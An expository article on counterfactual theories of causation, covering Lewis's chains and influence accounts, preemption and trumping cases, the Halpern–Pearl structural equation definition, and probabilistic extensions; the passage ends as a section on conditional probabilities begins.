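# Counterfactual theories of causation and probabilistic preemption

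## Dependence, causal chains and the assumption of determinism

Counterfactual theories explain causation using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In the simplest version, one event caused another if both occurred and the second would not have occurred without the first. If a window broke when someone threw a stone, and it would have stayed whole without the throw, then the throw caused it to break. The best-known counterfactual theory of causation is that of the American philosopher David Lewis, who published it in 1973 and was still revising it in 2000. Lewis developed it for a deterministic world, in which the present state of things and the laws of nature settle everything that will happen. The theory needs repair to handle causes that only raise the chance of their effects. The hardest cases to handle are those of probabilistic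 preemption, in which one event produces the effect, while a backup that also had some chance of producing it does not.

The theory concerns singular claims, such as "the short circuit caused this fire". It does not cover general claims, such as "short circuits cause fires", which can be true even if a particular short circuit did no harm. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, also set aside the habit of picking out one cause as "the" cause. Lightning caused the forest fire, but so did the oxygen and the dry wood, though people rarely mention them.

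The counterfactual idea of causation goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause first by regular succession and then, "in other words", as something without which the effect would never have existed. The two definitions are not equivalent, and for two centuries most philosophers took up only the first. On a typical modern version of it, a cause is an indispensable part of a set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, suffices for the effect. Beebee (2022), in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, traces Lewis's break with this tradition to a term paper he wrote in 1958, at about seventeen. Lawyers had long asked whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, though Lewis apparently did not know this. Philosophers had avoided counterfactual definitions because they had no good account of what makes a counterfactual true.

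### Closest worlds

If someone had struck this match, it would have lit, but not if they had struck it in a room without oxygen. Judging a counterfactual therefore requires holding some facts fixed, such as the presence of oxygen and the dryness of the match, while letting others change. Which facts to hold fixed depends on the supposition. In the 1940s Nelson Goodman proposed keeping the facts that would still be true if the supposition were true, but he recognized that this explains one counterfactual by another.

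Robert Stalnaker and Lewis avoided the circularity by using possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been, ranked by how closely each resembles the actual world. On Lewis's truth condition, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. If A holds in no possible world, the counterfactual is trivially true. When there are closest A-worlds, the counterfactual is true just when C holds at all of them.

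Lewis requires that any two worlds be comparable in closeness to the actual world, though they may tie, and that no other world be as close to the actual world as it is to itself. It follows that if A and C are both true, so is the counterfactual "if A had held, C would have held". Counterfactuals are also not transitive. Even if B would have held had A held, and C would have held had B held, C need not have held had A held. The closest B-worlds may be closer than any A-world, and C may be true in those B-worlds but false in the closest A-worlds. Lewis's treatment of preemption depends on this failure of transitivity.

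### Holding the past fixed

Suppose that low air pressure makes a barometer fall and then brings a storm. The barometer's fall does not cause the storm, but the simple theory would count it as a cause if we reasoned that, had the barometer not fallen, the pressure would not have been low and so there would have been no storm.

The faulty step reasons from an effect back to its own cause, and philosophers call such a counterfactual a backtracking one. People do use them, usually marked by "have to". Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, gives the example of someone who says that, had they jumped out of the window, there would have to have been a safety net. Lewis excludes such reasoning from judgements about causes. A non-backtracking counterfactual leaves the past as it was until just before the supposed change. The pressure would therefore still have been low, the barometer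 would somehow have stuck, and the storm would still have arrived on time, so the storm does not depend on the barometer.

Requiring causes to come before their effects is not enough, because a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Hall rejects this shortcut partly on this ground in *Two Concepts of Causation*, as Lewis had done. Lewis also objected that it would rule out backward causation by stipulation, when physics should settle whether anything causes its own past.

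Lewis held the past fixed to avoid a consequence of determinism. If the laws are deterministic and nothing may violate them, a world in which the barometer reads differently must have had a different past all the way back. Lewis found it absurd that the slightest difference now should require this. He thought a world departs less from actuality if it keeps the whole past and allows one small, local breach of the actual laws, a "small miracle", just before the barometer would have fallen.

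Lewis later tried to show that similarity between worlds, properly weighed, favours a fixed past over a fixed future without any stipulation. Adam Elga objected in 2000 with the example of an egg that a cook cracks into a hot pan. If we shift a few molecules in the pan just after the egg has cooked and run the laws backwards from there, the egg stays in the pan instead of leaping back into its shell, and it rots as we go further back. The result is a bizarre but lawful history in which nobody cracked the egg, joined by one small miracle to a future exactly like the actual one. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, call the argument very persuasive. It damages Lewis's explanation of why the past is fixed. A theory of causation can still adopt the rule that the past is held fixed, but only by making the stipulation Lewis wanted to avoid.

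### Dependence and chains

Lewis's theory of 1973 then takes three definitions. Let c and e be two distinct events that actually occurred.

- e depends counterfactually on c if, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred.
- A causal chain is a finite series of actual events in which each depends on the one before.
- c is a cause of e if there is a causal chain from c to e.

The requirement that c and e be distinct rules out cases where one event is part of the other. For example, someone would not have written "Larry" without writing "rr", so the dependence is real, but writing "rr" is only a part of writing "Larry". Ordinary dependence also requires that e would have occurred if c had, but the definition can omit this because it is automatically true when both events occurred.

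On Lewis's account, a single step of dependence is already a chain, so dependence is enough for causation. It is not required, since an event at the end of a long chain may not depend on the event at the start. Some philosophers object to treating the first event in such a chain as a cause of the last. In an example of Ned Hall's, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the walking on depends on the ducking, but it sounds odd to call the boulder a cause of the hiker's walking on. Lewis accepted this result, arguing that historians trace chains in just this way and would otherwise have little to say about causes.

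### Two assassins

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator, having agreed that one of them will shoot. A pulls the trigger, and B sees this and holds fire. A's bullet kills the dictator.

A's taking aim was a cause of the death and B's was not, yet the death depends on neither. B would have fired in A's absence, and A would have fired whether or not B was there. This is preemption, in which one event causes the effect while a backup that could have caused it does not. Regularity theories wrongly count B as a cause, because both assassins belong to sets of conditions sufficient for the death. The simple counterfactual theory instead fails to count A as a cause.

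Lewis looks for an event between A's taking aim and the death, such as the presence of A's bullet halfway to its target. The bullet would not have been there if A had not taken aim, so its presence depends on A's taking aim. If the bullet had been absent at that point but the past had been the same, A would still have fired, and B would still have seen it and given up. With no bullet in the air and nobody about to shoot, the dictator would have lived. So the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on A's aim, which makes a chain of two links. No such chain runs from B to the death. The argument would fail if backtracking were allowed, because one could then say that without the bullet A would not have fired, and so B would have.

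The middle event can be any event on the actual route to the effect that occurs after the backup has been cut off and before the two routes merge. A's pull on the trigger is too early, because B would have fired without it, so the death does not depend on it. An event on both routes is too late, because it would have occurred by the backup's route anyway and so does not depend on the preempting cause. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986) illustrates this with a diagram in which a firing neuron sets off one line of neurons and shuts down another that would have led to the same effect.

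Lewis took about fifteen years to arrive at causal chains, though the solution looks obvious in hindsight. Beebee reports that Lewis's teacher Jerome Shaffer had pointed out the general problem on the 1958 paper, using the example of a book held up by both a table and a rope, which stays put if either is removed. In 1961 Lewis thought it legitimate both to affirm and to deny that a preempting drug had cured the patient. In May 1971 he still identified causation with dependence. The chains seem to date from late 1972 or early 1973.

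### Two rocks

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering.

Here the search for a middle event fails. Suzy's rock halfway to the bottle depends on her throw, as A's bullet depended on A. But the shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock being there, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Choosing a middle event closer to the bottle does not help, because even when Suzy's rock is a centimetre from the glass, Billy's is still in the air behind it. Holding the past fixed gave the right result for the assassins because B had already given up, but it makes things worse here because the past includes Billy's throw.

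The cases differ in when the backup process is cut off. In early preemption, the main process or an offshoot of it cuts off the backup before the main process is complete. In late preemption, only the effect cuts it off. In Billy's case, his rock has nothing to hit because the bottle is already gone. If Billy had stood by, ready to throw in case Suzy did not, the preemption would have been early, and the chain of dependence through her rock in flight would have held.

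Lewis explains in the postscripts that he ignored late preemption for years because he assumed it had a ready answer. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later and in a slightly different way, and one may call that a different event. The actual shattering then does depend on her throw. But the delay can be arbitrarily short, so this answer requires that the tiniest difference in time or manner make a different event. Suppose Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly changes his death, so by this strict standard the dinner is one of the death's causes. By the same reasoning, when a soldier in a firing squad does not shoot, his restraint is a cause of the victim's death, since one more bullet would have made a minute difference. Lewis could not find a principled way to apply the strict standard to the shattering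 but not to these deaths. He tried another solution in 1986 and abandoned it in 2000 for a new theory, causation as influence.

### Determinism and chance

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at a time, together with the laws, fixes everything that follows. In Lewis's formulation, no two worlds that always obey the actual laws are exactly alike up to some time and different afterwards. Determinism is a thesis about laws, and it doesn't imply that anyone could predict the future or that every event has a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* notes that philosophers sharply distinguish theories of what causation is from the question of whether determinism is true.

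Chance is the objective probability of a single event at a given time. The chance that a particular atom decays in the next hour is a feature of the atom and the laws, whatever a physicist expects. Chance can change over time, so an event that had a low chance at noon may have a high one by 12:55. For Lewis, genuine chance is the uncertainty that remains given all the laws and all earlier conditions. A roulette wheel in a deterministic world would have only "counterfeit" chance, since details too small to detect already fix where the ball will land. Glynn, in *Deterministic Chance*, argues instead that there are genuine chances between 0 and 1 in deterministic worlds, and Briggs, in *Why Lewisians Should Love Deterministic Chance*, defends the same possibility with casinos, statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory in mind. The standard puzzles about chancy causes don't depend on this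 dispute, because their inventors stipulate that the laws and the past leave the outcome open.

A theory of causation that worked only under determinism would be of limited use. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) thinks it more likely than not that most or all actual causation is probabilistic. He leaves the matter to physics, where some interpretations of quantum theory have quantum states collapse at random and others, such as Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic. People who believe in widespread chance still say that sparks cause fires, and it would be preposterous to tell them that they are all mistaken.

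Lewis wrote in the 1973 paper that he left chance out because the repair would lead too far into disputes about the foundations of probability. In 1986 he added that he had done it for brevity, since he had shortened the paper at the request of the conference's programme chairman. The full-length version already had a treatment of chancy causes. A term paper of his from November 1963, which Beebee describes, contains an earlier hint of that treatment. In its example, pressing a button gives a 75 per cent chance that a light flashes and a 25 per cent chance that a bell rings. Somebody presses it and the bell rings. Lewis held that the pressing explains the ringing, even though the ringing was unlikely, because it would have been even less likely without the pressing.

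A counterfactual theory seems well placed to handle chancy causation. Regularity theories require a cause to suffice for its effect, together with other conditions, and a chancy cause never does. Dependence requires only that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Lewis worried in 1973 that by ignoring chance he was wasting the most striking advantage of his theory. Some chancy cases need no new definition. Suppose that someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source, so that the bomb explodes if the counter registers enough clicks in ten minutes, and it explodes. The connection did not guarantee an explosion. But if the bomb would have had no chance of exploding without the connection, the explosion depends on it in the sense Lewis defined in 1973.

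In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the case, the bomb has a dial. On the low setting, an explosion is possible but very unlikely. Someone turns the dial up, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, but it is false that the bomb would not have exploded without the turn, because it might have exploded on the low setting too. Among the worlds where the dial stays low, there are close ones where nothing happens and others, on the face of it just as close, where the bomb explodes by luck. Lewis's condition requires the same outcome in all the closest worlds, so it is not met. "It would have exploded anyway" is false for the same reason.

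Chance also raises problems for the counterfactuals themselves. Collins and colleagues consider a fair and genuinely chancy coin. Before the toss, it seems wrong to say that the coin would land heads if tossed, even if it is then tossed and does land heads. This suggests that worlds where it lands tails are as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, which Lewis's ranking of worlds forbids. But if someone turns down a bet and the coin then lands the right way, "you would have won" sounds true. Williams (2007), in *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, finds a strong case against Lewis's original account of counterfactuals under chancy laws and offers a revised ranking.

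Causal chains do not avoid this problem, because each link is a claim that one event would not have occurred without another. If B still had a slight chance of shooting after lowering the gun, the dictator might have died without A's bullet, so the second link fails even though A was clearly the killer. In 1986 Lewis replied by comparing chances instead of outcomes. Whether this works, and what could work better, depends on how to interpret "would not have occurred" when the effect might or might not have occurred without the cause.

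## Two later theories of preemption that assume determinism

Lewis's causal chain account does not count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle's breaking, because Billy's rock is on its way to the bottle until the moment hers arrives. Two theories published around 2000 deal with such cases. Lewis considered how the breaking would have varied if Suzy's throw had varied, not only whether the bottle would have broken without it. Christopher Hitchcock, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl still asked whether the bottle would have broken without her throw, but held fixed that Billy's rock never hit. Both theories identify her throw as a cause if the laws are deterministic, but each contains a step that fails if the laws are indeterministic.

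### Causation as influence

Lewis had long resisted saying that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event. In his later lectures, he said that nobody has a settled view on how much an event can change and remain the same event. He once postponed a seminar talk from October to December and thought of it as the same talk, though the discussion must have been quite different. He therefore wanted a theory that works whatever the answer is, and a 1998 proposal by L. A. Paul gave him most of it. On Paul's account, e depends on c if, without c, e would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Suzy's throw hastened the shattering and Billy's did not, whether or not a later shattering would have been the same event. Lewis added causes that delay the effect or change its manner.

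He then defined an alteration of an event as a version of it, or of a very similar event, specified by its exact time and manner. The shattering exactly as it happened is one alteration, and a shattering a millisecond later is another. The theory leaves open whether these are one event or two.

Lewis treated the cause in the same way. The closest world without Suzy's throw may be one where she throws almost exactly as she did and the bottle breaks almost exactly as it did. Considering many alterations of the throw avoids having to choose one way for it to be absent.

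Suppose c and e are distinct events that actually occurred, and c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on are a substantial range of alterations of c, including the actual one, none of them too distant from what happened. Suppose also that if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred, if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred, and so on, where e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are alterations of e. If these alterations of e are not all the same, c influences e. Lewis compared this to finding a complicated machine and wiggling one part at a time to see what else moves. Ordinary dependence is the simplest pattern of influence, with only two outcomes, e and its absence.

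If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, thrown a little sooner, or aimed at the neck of the bottle instead of its side, the bottle would have broken in a correspondingly different way. The same changes to Billy's throw, with Suzy's held fixed, would have made at most an imperceptible difference to the shattering. So Suzy's throw influences the shattering and Billy's does not.

Lewis still defines causation as a chain, now of steps of influence. He needs the chain because influence alone misses some easy cases of early preemption, including one he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to act in a certain way and reads his brain to see whether he will. He will, so she leaves him alone. Otherwise she would have taken control and produced the same behaviour. However one alters Jones's initial brain state, he does the same thing, so that state does not influence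 what he does. It does influence a middle event, made up of his brain state after the reading and her decision to stay out. By then it is too late for her to step in, so the middle event influences his behaviour.

### The major and the sergeant

The theory also covers a kind of preemption that Lewis had thought impossible, which Jonathan Schaffer discovered and called trumping. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both orders, but they know that they must obey the superior officer, so they advance because of the major. If either officer had been silent, they would still have advanced. The backup process may never be cut off, because for all anyone knows, the sergeant's order travels as far through each soldier's brain as it would have if the major had been silent.

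In Schaffer's own example, no process can be interrupted. He stipulates that, under the laws of magic, the first spell cast on a given day takes effect at midnight, with no steps in between. Merlin casts a prince-to-frog spell in the morning, Morgana casts another in the evening, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell caused the transformation, but it didn't interrupt a process from Morgana's spell, because there was none.

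Influence distinguishes the major's order from the sergeant's. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" while the sergeant still shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have taken cover, but if only the sergeant had changed his order, they would still have advanced. Lewis also dropped quasi-dependence, his 1986 solution, because of trumping. Quasi-dependence counted a process as causal if a copy of it with no backup present would show dependence, and the sergeant's order passes that test even though the major's order trumps it.

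### Objections under determinism

Billy's throw does influence the shattering if the throw is altered enough. Had he thrown early enough for his rock to arrive first, the bottle would have broken sooner. Lewis replies that such alterations are too distant to count when comparing the two throws, and he hopes that "too distant" is vague in the same way as ordinary talk about causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory then needs some measure of distance, since similar alterations of Suzy's throw must count.

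Lewis's theory also counts too many things as causes. The gravity of a distant planet slightly bends the path of Suzy's rock, and so does the gravity of Billy's rock. Lewis compares ignoring such differences to calling a box empty when it has a little dust in it. But he sees that if the two throws were close together and very similar, removing Suzy's throw would also make only a tiny difference. So he adds that her throw still makes much more difference than Billy's, and that people speak of a large difference of degree as if it were all or nothing. If Billy's throw made about as much difference as hers, it would be a joint cause.

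This answer is more convincing for the planets than for Boddie's dinner. His full stomach noticeably changed when and how the poison killed him, and Collins regards the case as a counterexample. Jonathan Bennett's example of December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February is similar, since the rain influences the fire but few people would call it a cause. Lewis accepts that an event can be a cause of something it delays. He counts the doctors who treated the outlaw Ned Kelly's wounds, so that he would live to be hanged, as joint causes of Kelly's actual death.

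Influence can also be absent where causation is present. Collins reports Jacob Rosen's suggestion that Merlin might have only one spell and be able to cast it only at noon. Morgana's spell would have had the same result, so nothing about the midnight change varies with what Merlin does, yet his spell is still the cause.

### What influence requires of the laws

Lewis limits his 2000 paper to deterministic laws in its first footnote, because chancy causation raises separate problems. In the lectures, he discusses chance for about a page, then sets it aside in the hope that the same solutions would apply.

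The definition of influence relies on determinism in the words "e₁ would have occurred". Suppose that flying objects sometimes make small random jumps, as Lewis imagines when he argues against quasi-dependence. If Suzy had thrown a tenth of a second sooner, her rock might have struck the side of the bottle, or its neck, or nothing. None of these is the outcome that would have occurred, so nothing can take the place of e₁. The only such counterfactual that is still true is the one about the throw exactly as it was, because Lewis's ranking of worlds makes any counterfactual true if both its parts are true. That gives only one outcome, and influence requires at least two different ones.

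Influence is more vulnerable to chance than the dependence of the 1973 theory. On the older theory, all that matters is whether the bottle would have broken, so chance in how the cracks run makes no difference. But an alteration of the breaking includes the cracks, so even if Suzy's rock were certain to break the bottle, a little chance in the glass would make nearly every counterfactual in the pattern false. One could define alterations more coarsely, for example as "a shattering at about noon", but that does not help if her rock might miss. Influence does hold when some alteration of the cause would have left the effect with no chance of occurring, as when nobody connects the bomb to the Geiger counter. But this is the same dependence as in the 1973 theory, and it fails when there is a backup cause.

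The obvious repair is to let the chances vary instead of the outcomes, so that c influences e if the chances of the various alterations of e would differ from one alteration of c to another. Lewis says in the lectures that his more complicated patterns of dependence come in probabilistic versions, though he does not work this one out. Suzy's throw passes the new test, but unfortunately so does Billy's.

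Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and has a 0.1 chance of breaking the bottle. Billy's comes just behind and has a 0.9 chance if the bottle is still there. Suzy's rock breaks it. When the rocks left their hands, the chance of a shattering was 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If Billy had thrown less accurately, with a 0.8 chance of success, the chance would have been 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. So the chance of the effect varies with Billy's throw, although his rock never touched the bottle.

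Lewis also cannot appeal to the degree of influence, because with these numbers Billy's throw influences the shattering more than Suzy's does. If Suzy had doubled her own chance of success to 0.2, the chance of a shattering would have risen only from 0.91 to 0.92. If Billy had aimed at the neck instead of the side, a 0.81 chance of a bottle broken at the side would have become a 0.81 chance of one broken at the neck, whereas the same change by Suzy would have shifted a chance of 0.1. In the deterministic case, small changes to Billy's throw made no difference because Suzy's rock was bound to break the bottle first. Once her rock may miss, changes to Billy's throw affect what is likely to happen.

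Lewis knew of a simpler form of the difficulty. Two terrorists put unreliable bombs on Flight 13 and Flight 17. Only the bomb on Flight 13 explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster", which it would have run for either flight. The bomb on Flight 17 made that headline more likely but did not cause it. Lewis wanted to count only increases in the chance of the events that actually caused the effect. He saw that including this condition in a definition of causation would make the definition circular, and he had no alternative wording to offer.

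### Equations and interventions

Hitchcock and the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl took a different approach, which identifies the backup's contribution and holds it fixed. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) combined the counterfactual theory with causal modelling, a set of techniques from econometrics, epidemiology and artificial intelligence. Halpern and Pearl gave a related definition of causation in *Causes and Explanations* in 2001 and revised it in 2005. They trace the use of equations in causal models to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s.

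A causal model in this sense is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) illustrates this with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, F = max(L, M). If it takes both, F = min(L, M). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side determines the left and not the other way round. So if a fire starts in some other way, it does not follow that lightning struck.

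An intervention, written do(M = 0), replaces the equation for M with M = 0. The other equations stay the same, and solving the new set shows what would have happened if M had been 0. An intervention plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle. It changes nothing that M depends on, so these counterfactuals do not backtrack.

Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, applies this to a case of early preemption. Don Corleone orders Sonny to shoot Police Chief McCluskey at a parade. Don Barzini, unaware of this, orders Turk to do the same. Sonny has a shorter distance to travel, so he arrives first and kills McCluskey, and Turk does not shoot. If Sonny had not shot, Turk would have, and Turk never misses. Let C be 1 if Corleone gives his order, B be 1 if Barzini gives his, S be 1 if Sonny shoots, T be 1 if Turk shoots, and D be 1 if McCluskey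 dies.

- S = C: Sonny shoots just in case Corleone orders him to.
- T = min(B, 1 − S): Turk shoots just in case Barzini orders him to and Sonny does not shoot.
- D = max(S, T): McCluskey dies just in case at least one of them shoots.

The table gives the solution for the actual orders, C = 1 and B = 1, and for five interventions.

| Situation | S | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
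| do(C = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(C = 0, T = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(B = 0, S = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B = 1, S = 0, T = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

McCluskey would die with or without Corleone's order, so his death does not depend on it. Hitchcock therefore examines each route from cause to effect separately. He holds every variable that lies between cause and effect but off the route at its actual value, and then changes the cause. If the effect changes, the route is active, and the first event caused the last. For the route C–S–D, he holds T at its actual value of 0. Then do(C = 0) makes D = 0, so the route is active and Corleone's order is a cause. The only route from Barzini's order is B–T–D, which leaves no variable to hold fixed. McCluskey still dies under do(B = 0) because Sonny shoots him, so this route is not active.

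The same equations fit Suzy's late preemption of Billy if C and B stand for the two throws, S and T for the two rocks hitting the bottle, and D for the shattering. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Collins finds this counterfactual a little weird, since it describes an accurately thrown rock that reaches an intact bottle and somehow fails to hit it. The result also depends on giving the hits their own variables. A model with only the throws and the shattering would have the equation D = max(C, B), in which the two throws play the same role. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event may be an actual cause in one model but not in a closely related one.

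### The Halpern–Pearl conditions

Holding variables at their actual values is not enough when two causes are each sufficient and neither preempts the other. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a fire, and either would have started it alone. The fire does not depend on the lightning while the match is in place. Halpern and Pearl still count the lightning as a cause, because the fire would depend on it if the arsonist had dropped no match. They therefore allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. But McCluskey's death would have depended on Barzini's order if Sonny had not shot, so their definition needs a further clause to avoid counting that order as a cause.

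The notation do(X = x) ⇒ φ means that φ would hold after an intervention that sets X to x. In a given model with given background conditions, the event X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true.
- AC2: The variables whose values the model determines divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W. There are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that (a) do(X = x′, W = w′) ⇒ not-φ, and (b) do(X = x, W = w′, Z′ = z\*) ⇒ φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z\* stands for the actual values.
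- AC3: X is minimal, so that it contains nothing irrelevant to AC1 and AC2.

Roughly, Z is the process that leads from the cause to the effect, and W is everything else. Condition (a) requires that, with W set to the chosen values, the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Condition (b) requires that, with the cause present and W set to the same values, the effect would have occurred no matter which variables in Z were also set to their actual values. This is the 2001 definition. The 2005 revision also requires (b) to hold when any subset of the variables in W takes the chosen values, because the original allowed too many suppositions.

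For Corleone's order, let Z contain C, S and D, and let W contain B and T at their actual values, 1 and 0. Then do(C = 0, B = 1, T = 0) gives D = 0, which satisfies (a). If C is set back to 1, Sonny shoots and McCluskey dies, whether or not one also sets S to its actual value of 1. So (b) holds, and Corleone's order is an actual cause.

For Barzini's order, let Z contain B, T and D, and let W contain C at 1 and S at 0. If Sonny does not shoot, McCluskey dies only if Barzini gives his order, so (a) holds. But (b) requires that McCluskey would still have died if Barzini had given the order, Sonny had not shot, and Turk had done nothing, as he actually did. The last row of the table shows that McCluskey would have lived. Other divisions of the variables also fail (a) or (b). If T goes into W, the death no longer depends on the order, and if only C or only S goes into W, Turk's actual inaction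 still violates (b).

Halpern found that situations that people judge differently can have equations of the same form. He concluded that a model must also represent what is normal, so that a supposition counts only if it is more normal than what actually happened. His example is a man who leaves work at his usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic. People blame the traffic, though he would also have been on time if he had left ten minutes early.

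### Where the conditions need certainty

An equation such as S = C allows Sonny only one response to each order. If he might disobey, the model needs a probability for each response instead. Fenton-Glynn shows that both parts of AC2 then fail for Corleone. Condition (a) requires that McCluskey would have lived if Corleone had given no order and Turk had not shot, but McCluskey might have had a fatal heart attack. Condition (b) requires that McCluskey would have died if Corleone had given the order and Turk had not shot, but Sonny might have disobeyed or missed.

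Either (a) or (b) can fail while the other holds. If only a bullet could have killed McCluskey and Sonny is a poor shot, (a) holds and (b) fails. If Sonny is infallible but McCluskey has a weak heart, (b) holds and (a) fails. Hitchcock's test of the route C–S–D also fails in the weak heart case, because it too requires that McCluskey would have lived.

Lewis's ranking of worlds does not make (b) true here. Under that ranking, the counterfactual would be true automatically, because Corleone did give the order, Turk did not shoot and McCluskey did die. But do(C = 1) supposes that something outside the model brings about the order, and the chancy steps that follow could then go either way. Even if (b) were true, (a) would still fail, because McCluskey might have died anyway if Corleone had given no order.

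## Lewis's extension to causes that raise the chance

McCluskey might have died even if Corleone had given no order, but he would have been much less likely to. In Postscript B (1986), Lewis bases his treatment of chancy causes on this weaker kind of claim. If c and e are distinct events that actually occurred, then e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c.

### The bomb and the dial

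Suppose the Geiger counter wired to the bomb registers five clicks in ten minutes on average. The bomb explodes at the end of the ten minutes if the counter has registered at least the number of clicks set on the dial. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of radioactive decays, gives the chance of an explosion at each setting.

| Situation | Clicks needed | Chance of explosion |
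|---|---|---|
| No bomb connected | none would do | 0 |
| Dial on low | 12 | 0.5% |
| Dial one step below high | 4 | 73% |
| Dial on high | 3 | 88% |

Suppose someone turns the dial from low to high and the bomb explodes. Without the turn, the chance of an explosion would have been 0.5 per cent instead of 88 per cent, so the explosion depends on the turn. If someone turns the dial from high to low and the bomb still explodes, the explosion doesn't depend on the turn, because the turn made it less likely.

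The actual chance of the effect need not be high. If the bomb explodes on the low setting, the person who connected it still caused the explosion, because there would have been no chance of one without the connection. Lewis points out that if unlikely events could not have causes, anyone could connect a bomb, set the dial low enough and be sure of not causing an explosion. But people would say only that someone who did this was unlikely to cause one.

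Chances change over time, so Lewis has to specify when to compare them. He compares the actual chance of e immediately after c with the chance e would have had at that moment without c. Before c, the two chances would be equal because the histories would not yet have diverged. Luck would distort a later comparison. For example, if nine minutes pass without a click, the chance of an explosion falls to 1.4 per cent even on the high setting. Three clicks in the last minute would still set the bomb off, and turning up the dial would still be a cause.

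"Much less" means less by a large factor, so Lewis treats a fall from 100 per cent to 10, from 10 to 1 and from 1 to 0.1 alike. If he required a large difference instead, no unlikely event could depend on anything, because a chance of 1 per cent can fall by only one percentage point. It also isn't enough that the chance would have been low without c. With the dial on low, the chance would have been low whether or not a bystander had sneezed, so the sneeze would count as a cause. Because Lewis requires "much less", small increases don't count. Moving the dial from four clicks to three raises the chance from 73 to 88 per cent, which is hardly a large factor, though Lewis gives no cut-off.

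The probability also has to be part of the counterfactual's consequent. Lewis's claim is that if nobody had turned the dial, the chance of an explosion would have been 0.5 per cent. Assigning a probability of 0.5 per cent to the claim that the bomb would have exploded if nobody had turned the dial is different, because it presupposes a fact about what the bomb would have done. Lewis's counterfactual can be plainly true even though the outcome is open. The bomb explodes in some of the closest worlds and not in others, but its chance of exploding, just after the time when the dial was actually turned, is the same in all of them.

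Even the chance need not have a single value. Suppose that if nobody had touched a loose dial, it might have slipped to ten clicks or stayed at twelve. The chance would then have been about 3 per cent or 0.5 per cent, both much less than 88 per cent.

Under deterministic laws, every event has a chance of either 1 or 0 at all earlier times. Since e occurred, its chance just after c was 1, and the only much lower value possible is 0. So the new definition requires that e would have had no chance without c, and hence would not have occurred, which is dependence as Lewis defined it in 1973.

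Critics object to the step from "no chance" to "would not have occurred" because a fair spinner stops at some exact angle, although each exact angle has probability zero. Lewis replies that these critics have rounded an infinitesimal chance down to zero. But the usual law of radioactive decay uses ordinary real numbers and, as Hájek (2025) notes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, gives every exact moment of decay a probability of zero. Lewis's reply therefore requires a nonstandard probability theory that allows infinitesimal chances.

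Lewis also holds that nothing explains why a chancy event happened rather than not, even if it had a cause. Turning the dial may cause the bomb to explode, but the same past and laws also allowed it not to explode.

### Chains that lower the chance

Lewis defines causation by chains of dependence, as he did in 1973. Each event in a chain must now raise the chance of the next, but the first need not raise the chance of the last.

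His example has two systems that can produce the same effect, one much more reliable than the other. The reliable one is already running. Someone throws a switch that turns it off and starts the unreliable one, which happens to work. Suppose the reliable system has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the unreliable one has a 40 per cent chance of getting halfway and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of finishing. Throwing the switch cuts the chance of the effect from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. It is still a cause, because the unreliable system produces the effect.

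The chain runs through the halfway stage. If nobody had thrown the switch, the unreliable system would have had no chance of reaching that stage, instead of a 40 per cent chance. If it had not reached that stage, the effect would have had no chance of occurring, instead of a 50 per cent chance, because the reliable system was already off. As with the assassins, this argument fails if one backtracks and supposes that without the halfway stage nobody would have thrown the switch. Chains give the right answer here, but the definition gives the wrong answer in some other cases where the main process and the backup are both chancy.

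### Counterfactual chances and conditional probabilities

Most earlier probabilistic theories of causation used conditional probabilities. The probability of E given C is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of C. On the simplest theory of this kind, C causes E if E is more probable given C than given the absence of C.

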